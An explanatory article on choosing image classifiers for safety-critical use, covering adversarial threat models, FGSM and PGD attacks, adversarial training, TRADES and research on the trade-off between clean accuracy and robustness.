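# Choosing vision models for safety-critical use: clean accuracy against adversarial robustness

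## What clean accuracy and adversarial robustness measure

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". Anyone choosing one for a vehicle or a medical device has to weigh clean accuracy against adversarial robustness, because the classifier that is better on one is often worse on the other. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Adversarial robustness is how well it keeps labeling images correctly when someone deliberately changes them, usually too slightly to alter what a person sees in them.

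An early experiment illustrates the choice between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained one network design twice on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The copy trained on ordinary digits got 99.2% of the test set right, but a simple attack cut that to 6.4%. The copy they attacked throughout training got 98.8% right, and 95.6% under the same attack. Most people would accept losing 0.4 points of clean accuracy for that gain. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the loss was larger. Ordinary training reached 95.2% and training under attack only 87.3%, and the hardest attack they ran still reduced the second network's accuracy to 45.8%. Whether 45.8% under attack justifies losing about eight points of clean accuracy depends on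 who might attack and how much harm an error would do, but first on what the 45.8% measures.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, x. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, and with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. Each entry is a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using parameters θ set during training, and outputs one score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

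Training relies on a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when a network with parameters θ gives the true label y of an image x a low probability. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss. It can just as easily compute the gradient with respect to x, which gives the direction to move each pixel value to increase the loss, and most of the attacks below need only this second gradient.

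An adversarial example is an input x′ = x + δ that stays close to x and still shows the same object, but that the classifier gets wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described such inputs for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered a range of photographs until AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every one of them an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps. Random noise is far less effective. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hard to read, reduced it only to 51%.

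*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across the input. In a purely linear score, w·x, each of n input values has one weight. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of values, even though no single value moves by more than ε. With 150,528 values, ε = 4/255 and, for example, weights of size 0.01, the score moves by about 23.6. If the same small shifts had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.06. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper hypothesises that they are linear enough for this effect to occur, and supports this by showing that an attack built on the assumption worked.

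Adversarial robustness matters even when no one is attacking the system. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may well find it. The search covers only the changes it allows, so accuracy under large changes such as fog and motion blur needs its own test.

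### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A robustness figure means little until someone states the threat model: the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers.

An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the model must output a particular wrong label t. For example, an untargeted attack on a stop sign succeeds if the model classifies it as anything else, while a targeted attack might require the label "speed limit 80". Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not the other way round, so targeted attacks succeed less often on the same model.

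A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, and the details of any defence. A black-box attacker knows less, and Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) separate three cases in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes images that fool a substitute model and relies on them to fool the real one too. A score-based attack queries the real model and uses the class probabilities it returns. A decision-based attack also queries the real model but gets only the final label.

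Measured robustness depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. Mądry and colleagues ran the same seven-step attack, at the same budget, on their CIFAR-10 network. With full access, the attack left 50.0% accuracy. When they computed the altered images on an independently trained copy, it left 64.2%, and on a copy trained only with ordinary images, 86.0%. That last figure is barely below the network's clean accuracy, so on its own it would make the network look almost immune. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the design, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the reverse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that success rates from different threat models or goals cannot be compared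 directly because they measure different risks.

Researchers usually express the attacker's powers as a norm, which measures the size of the change δ, and a perturbation budget ε, the largest size they allow. Four norms are in common use. The last column of the table shows the size each one gives for a toy image whose three values change by 3, −4 and 0 steps.

| Norm | How to compute it | What it limits | Size of (3, −4, 0) |
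|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | count the entries where δᵢ ≠ 0 | how many values change, by any amount | 2 |
| ℓ1 | add up the absolute changes | the total change | 7 |
| ℓ2 | square the changes, add them, take the root | the straight-line distance between the images | 5 |
| ℓ∞ | take the largest absolute change | the change to any single value | 4 |

An ℓ0 or ℓ1 budget suits sparse attacks, which change a few values heavily, and an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget suits dense attacks, which spread over the whole image. Budgets in different norms do not convert into one another. For CIFAR-10, the public leaderboard behind *RobustBench* (2020) has one track at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and another at 0.5 in ℓ2. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls the ℓ2 threat the weaker one, and some arithmetic supports this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of 1.74, more than three times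 the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget also lets an attacker change a single value by 127/255, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids, so each budget allows some changes that the other does not.

For ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255. This means an attack may change each colour value by at most 4 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. A value of 2 may end up anywhere from 0 to 6, because attacks clip values that fall outside the scale to keep the image valid, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. An attack may change all 150,528 values at once, each in its own direction. The units of ε vary, so they need to be checked. When Mądry and colleagues write ε = 8 for CIFAR-10, they mean 8/255, but their ε = 0.3 for MNIST is on a scale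 from 0 to 1 and equals about 76 steps.

The budget is set on the assumption that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows. This makes the problem well defined but artificial, since an attacker with a sticker or a lamp is not bound by a limit on pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models highly limited but still defend their use. They judge that a model that fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks, although a model that withstands the bounded changes may still fail under the realistic ones.

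### The metrics and how to convert them

Clean accuracy is the fraction of test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the fraction of the same test images that the model labels correctly under every allowed change, including no change, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. The attack success rate leaves out the images that the model got wrong before the attack. It is the fraction of the remaining images that the attack turned into errors.

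Suppose a model has 80% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy. Out of 100 images, 80 start out right and 60 stay right. The attack has broken 20 of the 80, a success rate of 25%. In general:

attack success rate = 1 − (robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy)

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four current ImageNet classifiers trained to resist attack at 4/255. The best, a Swin-L, has 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The attack success rate is therefore 21.8% of the images it had classified correctly. A ResNet-101, an older and smaller design, falls from 71.0% to 42.2%, a success rate of 40.6%.

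The better model in that pair is better on every measure, but attack success rate and robust accuracy can also disagree. Suppose model A has 90% clean and 63% robust accuracy, and model B has 70% and 56%. The attack breaks 30% of A's correct answers and 20% of B's, so B looks more robust, but A still gets more images right under attack. A low attack success rate can simply mean that the model had fewer correct answers to lose, so when choosing between models, it is usually safer to look at robust accuracy first.

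Published attack success rates are defined in different ways. Dong and colleagues divide by the initially correct images for untargeted attacks and by all test images for targeted ones. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, lacked the originals for some sets of altered images, so they estimated the rate from two accuracy figures with the first formula above. When they tested this on 36 models and 19 attacks for which they had both versions, the estimate was about 3 points too low on average. Their alterations, such as coloured masks laid over the picture, had turned some wrong answers into right ones, which partly offset the drop in accuracy. The formula is exact only if every image the model initially gets wrong is still wrong after the alteration.

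The last basic metric, minimum distortion, is measured for each image. It is the size of the smallest change that causes an error, or zero if the model is already wrong. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) define robust accuracy at ε as the share of images whose minimum distortion is larger than ε. If five images have minimum distortions of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9 steps, clean accuracy is 80%, and robust accuracy is 40% at 4 steps and 20% at 8 steps. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the model's robustness curve.

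### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

Nobody can compute robust accuracy by trying every allowed change. At 4/255 most colour values have nine possible levels, and the count of allowed versions of one photograph can run to more than 143,000 digits. Attacks search instead, and the simplest search takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues called theirs the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

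x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the gradient of the loss for the true label y with respect to every pixel value. The attacker then raises each value by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows that in a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label t and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for t. FGSM with ε = 0.25 made one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

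One step is cheap and crude. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method aims at speed and makes no attempt to find the smallest harmful change. The gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, and a direction that looks good there may stop being good halfway to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient after each:

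xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. In the ℓ∞ norm, projection is clipping. If a colour value is originally 120, with ε = 4 levels and α = 2 levels, PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget, such as 121. If the gradient is positive, the value rises to 123. If the gradient is positive again, the value would rise to 125, but projection returns it to 124. If the sign then flips, the value drops to 122. PGD updates all the other values in the same way at the same time.

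The extra computation makes the attack more effective. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Under attacks with the same perturbation budget, its accuracy fell to 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss on ordinary images small. Mądry and colleagues looked for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

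min over θ of the average over (x, y) of ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD on every image against the current network, then updates the parameters using the altered images with their true labels. The attack starts afresh for each batch. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem says that a gradient taken at the true inner maximum gives a descent direction for the outer problem. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the main support for the procedure is that the worst-case loss does fall during training.

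Adversarial training can fail to make a model robust if the attack used to generate the training images is weak. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with FGSM and cut their model's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM images at large budgets could handle little beyond FGSM images and had no robustness to PGD. Network size also matters. In their tests, small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to one class. Adversarial training has remained in use, and the four ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues list were all trained this way with three-step PGD.

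### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every change within the budget, but an attack tries only some of those changes. Finding a change that causes an error proves that the model is not robust on that image, while finding none doesn't prove that it is, because the attack may have missed one. Accuracy measured under an attack is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy, and possibly much higher. An attack can also overestimate minimum distortion, since the smallest harmful change it finds may not be the smallest that exists.

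A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and testing more images does not correct this error. Clean accuracy does not have this bias, and its estimate approaches the true value for images like those tested as the test set grows. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed how large the error can get by attacking published defences with a method that estimates the direction of each step from the model's outputs, without relying on its gradients. Accuracy under attack fell from 75% to under 10% for one CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to zero for an ImageNet defence that cleans up images before classification. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network fell only slightly below the 47% it had in their tests.

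A model can still appear robust under one attack and fail under a stronger set of attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports tests on a face-recognition network at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Without any defence, the network had 95.8% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. With MID, a method for protecting the privacy of training data, it had 95.0% clean accuracy and 88.8% under Square, the only one of the four that uses output scores alone, but 0% under all four together. Stronger attacks usually lower measured accuracy even for robust models. The ResNet-101 in Reznik and colleagues' list has 46.5% accuracy under a hundred steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

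A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof, which no attack can supply. Certified accuracy gives such a bound. It is the share of images on which the model has been proved to make no error under any allowed change. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced.

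## Why the most accurate model need not be the most robust

Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps it predict the label, however faint. An attacker can reverse some of the faintest patterns without exceeding the perturbation budget, so using them makes the network easier to fool even though it raises clean accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows this happening in an artificial classification problem simple enough to work out by hand.

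### A problem where accuracy and robustness must conflict

The problem has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example consists of one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Here p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, so a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time.

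Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of this average alone is therefore correct on 99.87% of clean inputs, compared with 95% for one that uses only x₁.

Now suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to ε = 0.06, which is 2η. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 against the label moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, three standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so the classifier that uses only the average is right just 0.13% of the time. Moving the strong feature from 1 to 0.94 doesn't change its sign, so the classifier that uses only x₁ still gets 95%. Combining x₁ with the average doesn't help much. The classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy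 weights each by how informative it is, and it gets about 99.95% on clean examples but about 0.6% under this attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer design escapes the problem. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η:

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p ÷ (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor p ÷ (1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier using only x₁ reaches it.

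The limit arises because the attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class. The strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in about 5 of every 100 clean examples, where the weak ones are right, and in about 95 of every 100 attacked examples, where the strong one is right. The classifier cannot tell these cases apart. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it can get only one of the 5 clean examples wrong, so it can follow the strong feature in only a fifth of the disagreements. Under attack, that gives the right answer for a fifth of the 95 examples, or 19.

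The theorem covers every classifier, linear or not, and assumes full knowledge of the data distribution, so collecting more examples would not help. It requires p to be below 1, because a perfect strong feature would make the weak ones unnecessary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the result as a claim that distributions with this conflict exist, which leaves open whether real images follow one of them.

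Training determines which features a model uses. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier on a slightly easier version of the problem (η of at least 4/√d), standard training gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. They also prove that adversarial training drops the weak features and achieves accuracy p on both measures. They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers that told handwritten fives from sevens. The standard model gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to any pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε.

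### Clean error, boundary error and TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors a model makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy, and clean error is 1 minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, the surface where its prediction changes. These are the correctly classified images that an attacker can push across the boundary. The Swin-L classifier described earlier, with 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack, has a clean error of 20.3% and a boundary error of at least 17.4%. In the artificial problem above, the classifier that averages the weak features has a clean error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.74%, while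 the classifier that uses x₁ has a clean error of 5% and a boundary error of zero.

A classifier's robust error is the sum of its clean error and its boundary error, which is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but an attacker can make it misclassify. This holds for every classifier, so it doesn't by itself imply that accuracy and robustness conflict. They conflict when reducing boundary error requires raising clean error. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between strips of width ε, the furthest an attacker can move an input. A classifier that follows the strips makes no clean errors, but an attacker can move any input into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% clean error and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%, the lowest possible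 in this example.

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error. For two classes and a score f(X) whose sign is the prediction, it looks for:

min over f of the average over (X, Y) of ( φ(f(X)·Y) + max over ‖X′ − X‖ ≤ ε of φ(f(X)·f(X′)/λ) )

The function φ is a smooth loss that is large when its argument is negative. The first term is large when the model gets the clean image wrong. The second is large when some allowed change X′ gives a score of the opposite sign to the clean image's score, whatever the true label is. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the altered image and its true label. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example with strips, a very large λ gives the classifier that follows the strips, and a λ near zero gives the one that always answers "positive".

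With more than two classes, the second term becomes a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted class probabilities differ between the clean and the altered image. *THAT* (2021) criticizes this version because, when there are many classes, labels with near-zero probability together account for most of the objective even though they hardly affect the prediction.

Many papers replace λ with a weight β on the second term, so that a larger β favours robustness. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the effect of β on a subset of ImageNet with a budget of 0.005. Raising β from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 90.8% and raised accuracy under ten steps of PGD from 79.9% to 82.3%. Raising it to 6 lowered clean accuracy by another 1.8 points without improving robustness, so low clean accuracy is not evidence that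 a model is robust.

### Could one image classifier be both?

The theorem above proves that no model can be both accurate and robust on a particular artificial problem. That is a much stronger claim than that present training does not find such a model. For photographs, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) give people as a counterexample in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. A person who labels a photograph correctly will still label it correctly after a change too small for them to notice.

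Tsipras and colleagues anticipated this. They note that people score lower than models on some benchmarks, and suggest that part of the models' lead may come from brittle features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but not that it can match the clean accuracy of the best standard model.

Yang and colleagues measured directly how far apart the classes are. For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212, or about 54 of the 255 colour steps, while attacks are usually limited to 8. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it was 0.094, or 24 steps, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257. In the ImageNet subset, after they removed a few such images, it was 0.180, or 46 steps, with attacks limited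 to little more than one.

They then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy at budget r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An image of a dog is at distance 0 from the set of all dog images and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from the dog images and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. A change of exactly r could produce a tie. They argue that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does not carry over to images, because it assumes overlapping normal distributions and an attacker whose budget is as large as the distance between the class averages.

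The proof is sound, but it needs the distance between classes across all possible images, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the datasets. Separation between those images is consistent with the existence of an accurate and robust classifier, but doesn't establish it. If someone ran the same test on 50,000 examples drawn from the artificial problem, even the closest pair with opposite labels would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, compared with a budget of 0.06. The sample would pass easily, although the theorem rules out a classifier that is both highly accurate and robust on that problem. It would pass because almost any two examples in high dimensions differ a lot in at least one feature.

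Attempts to prove that all neural networks must trade accuracy for robustness have not succeeded. *On The Uncertainty Principle of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats a network's loss like a wave function in quantum mechanics, derives an inequality like Heisenberg's, and concludes that the trade-off is intrinsic. The inequality limits how narrow the loss function and its gradient can both be, but the paper only sketches the link between those widths and accuracy. Its MNIST results don't fit the conclusion well. Between the first and fiftieth pass through the training data, two of three networks improved in both clean and robust accuracy, one of them from 98.7% to 99.6% clean and from 90.9% to 98.3% robust. On CIFAR-10, all three networks gained clean accuracy and lost robustness, as the theory predicts.

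### Why training may fail to find it

There is better evidence that current training methods fall short. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Yang and colleagues' experiments correctly classified 99.8% of its training images when they were clean and about 93% when they were attacked. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was large enough to be both accurate and robust on its training images, but this did not carry over to new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES model from 48.6% to 52.3% and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged at 84.7%. The standard model's clean accuracy was 93.8%, so most of that gap remained.

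Raghunathan and colleagues explain how training on altered images can make a model less accurate even when a perfect model exists and every altered image has the correct label. In a small version of their linear example, the true rule multiplies three features by the weights 1, 0 and 2 and adds the results. A learner sees one example, (0, 0, 1), with the value 2, and picks the smallest weights that fit it, which are 0, 0 and 2. Adding a second example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct value of 1, changes the smallest weights that fit to 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 10, the average squared error on new examples rises from 1 to 2.75. This happens because two examples are too few to determine three weights, and choosing the smallest weights that fit them introduces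 an error in the weight of the feature that varies more.

If a shortage of data causes the trade-off, more data should reduce it. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as the labelled training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse. In their experiments, most clearly on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. Both results could be parts of one curve. Min and colleagues (2020) proved for a simple model that the gap first widens and then closes as data grows if perturbations are small, but remains even with unlimited data if they are large. They checked this only in simulations, and a gap that narrows over the available range of data may still level off above zero.

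Unlabelled images are easier to obtain than labelled ones. In robust self-training, a standard model first labels many unlabelled images. A second model then trains adversarially on the original and newly labelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's clean error is no higher than the standard model's and its robust error is equally low. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, measuring robust accuracy with a 20-step attack.

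| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

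The extra images improved both measures, by 4.5 and 12.7 points for adversarial training, so the earlier models had not reached a fixed limit. But a standard model that used the same unlabelled images still got 96.4%, 4.6 points more than the best robust model in the table. Yang and colleagues found a larger gap when they ran robust self-training with labelled data only.

An accurate and robust classifier may also exist but be impossible to learn from any realistic amount of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which one feature always has the sign of the label, so a learner can easily find a linear rule with 100% clean accuracy. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy also exists for every problem in the family, but the paper's "No Free Robustness" theorem shows that finding it can take an unrealistic amount of data. Results like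 this weaken the argument from human vision, because people may have learned to see from far more than a set of labelled photographs.

### Whether the definition of robust error creates the conflict

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as an error. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues (2022) argue that the correct answer may itself vary within the perturbation budget. Suppose 60% of people would call an image a cat, but only 40% would call a slightly altered version a cat. A model that reports exactly these probabilities is as good as a model can be, yet the usual robust error penalizes it for changing its answer. They propose the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which compares the model's probabilities for each altered image with the true probabilities for that image. A model that reports the true probabilities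 then has the lowest possible error, which removes this source of conflict between accuracy and robustness.

In the example with strips, the new definition gives a sensible result. An input that moves into the next strip has the other label there, so a classifier that follows the strips is right to change its answer. The definition also removes the conflict from Tsipras and colleagues' problem, but that result is less reassuring. An input with a strong feature of +1 and weak features averaging −0.03 usually comes from class −1, so −1 is the best guess from the input alone. But the attacker made this one from an example of class +1. If the original was a stop sign, it is still a stop sign after the attack, and a car that fails to stop has made a dangerous error under any definition. For safety, the usual definition of robust error is the right one as long as the attacker's budget is too small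 to change what the image shows.

Other definitions of robustness can hide failures. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes that if robustness means only that predictions stay constant under small changes to the input, a classifier that always predicts the same class is perfectly robust. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) adds that when a model is wrong more than half the time, making its predictions more stable can lower its accuracy on altered inputs, because its wrong answers also become more stable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies a looser requirement, under which a model may fail on a small fraction of the allowed changes. For some classes of problems, meeting this requirement barely reduces clean accuracy. It suits random disturbances,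 but a deliberate attacker searches for the changes on which the model fails.

The usual budget may be too large for some images. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks on large amounts of synthetic data. According to Zimmerli and colleagues' summary of that work, robust accuracy rises with model and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people. Those images no longer clearly show their original class, so a model that misclassifies them hasn't necessarily failed. This suggests that 100% is the wrong target at that budget. But such images explain only part of the roughly ten-point gap between the plateau and 100%, and the best model in the table above, at 63.1%, was far below the plateau.

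### What theory from 2026 adds

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that the conflict can be small. It compares the boundary of the most accurate possible classifier with that of the classifier that has the lowest robust error, without limiting the complexity of either. For two classes, and under conditions on how the data behave near the boundary, the distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth.

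Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier results for simple classifiers, and they count the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues among those, although it covers classifiers of any complexity. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues fix the data and describe what happens as the budget shrinks, whereas Tsipras and colleagues choose a budget just large enough to reverse every weak feature. The new bound also limits how far the boundary moves, not the loss of clean accuracy, so a small shift can still cause many errors if many images lie close to the boundary. The bound's constant typically grows with the number of input values.

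In two other results, the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness remains. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, outside a special case, adversarial training leaves a simplified kind of transformer with a fixed loss of clean accuracy, even with infinite data. The proof covers artificial data, not images. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies flexible classifiers trained on limited data. It compares how fast clean and robust error can be guaranteed to fall as the training set grows, and identifies a range of budgets in which no single method achieves the best rate for both. Within that range, a method that achieves the best rate for clean error must have a slower rate for robust error than the best one possible.

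Morris and colleagues also extend their bound to finite training sets, but the number of examples it requires shows that proving such a model exists is far from guaranteeing that training will find it. The number grows like (1/ε) raised to the power C·d, where d is the number of input values and C lies between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image and ε = 8/255, it has more than 6,900 digits. Fewer examples may well be enough in practice, since real images are much more regular than the theorem assumes, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, which has 50,000 images.

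## What comparisons of real models have found

Theory does not settle how much accuracy and robustness conflict in real models, and the answer depends on which models one compares. Studies disagree about whether more accurate standard models are easier to attack, but nearly all standard models fail under a strong attack. Among adversarially trained models, the more accurate ones are usually also more robust. Replacing a standard ImageNet classifier with an adversarially trained one of the same design lowers clean accuracy by roughly 7 to 9 points on average.

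### Standard models compared with one another

An early comparison concluded that the field had been buying accuracy with robustness. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers published between 2012 and 2017, none of them adversarially trained. They drew 1,000 validation images at random, dropped the ones that each model got wrong, and gave every remaining image a random wrong label as the attacker's target. For the ℓ∞ norm, they ran an iterated version of FGSM and searched for the smallest budget that worked. The attack succeeded on nearly every image for every model, so they compared the models by the size of the change it needed. Their fitted line is:

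ℓ∞ distortion = [2.9 · ln(clean error) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

AlexNet has a clean accuracy of 56.9%, or a clean error of 0.431. At that error, the line gives a distortion of about 0.038 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or 9.6 of the 255 colour steps. NASNet has a clean accuracy of 82.7%, or an error of 0.173, and the line gives a distortion of about 0.011, or 2.8 steps. Each halving of the error lowers the distortion by about 0.02.

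The line is weaker evidence than it looks. Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of the 18 models, the ones on the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model in the set is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A more accurate model on the frontier must therefore be less robust than a less accurate one, or the less accurate one wouldn't be there. So the line's direction follows from how they picked the six models, and only its steepness and shape are findings. Some of the other 12 models are far from the line. For example, MobileNet-0.50-160 has just 59.1% clean accuracy and is still one of the easiest models to attack.

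The line also can't be extended to current models. It reaches zero distortion at 88.2% clean accuracy, so it would predict negative distortion for a 2022 ImageNet classifier that Bunzel lists at 91.0%.

Su and colleagues attacked each model on images it had classified correctly, so the more accurate models might have faced harder images. They ruled this out as the explanation by repeating the attacks on the 327 images that all 18 models got right, where they found the same pattern. Image size may still play a part, because the models take inputs of different sizes and a larger input lets an attacker combine more small changes. The ℓ2 results correct for the number of pixels, but the ℓ∞ results do not.

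Within a family of similar designs, the conflict between accuracy and robustness mostly disappeared. Deeper ResNets, Inception networks and DenseNets were generally more accurate than shallower ones, and fooling them took slightly larger ℓ∞ changes to the image. Su and colleagues concluded that a model's design affects its robustness more than its size does.

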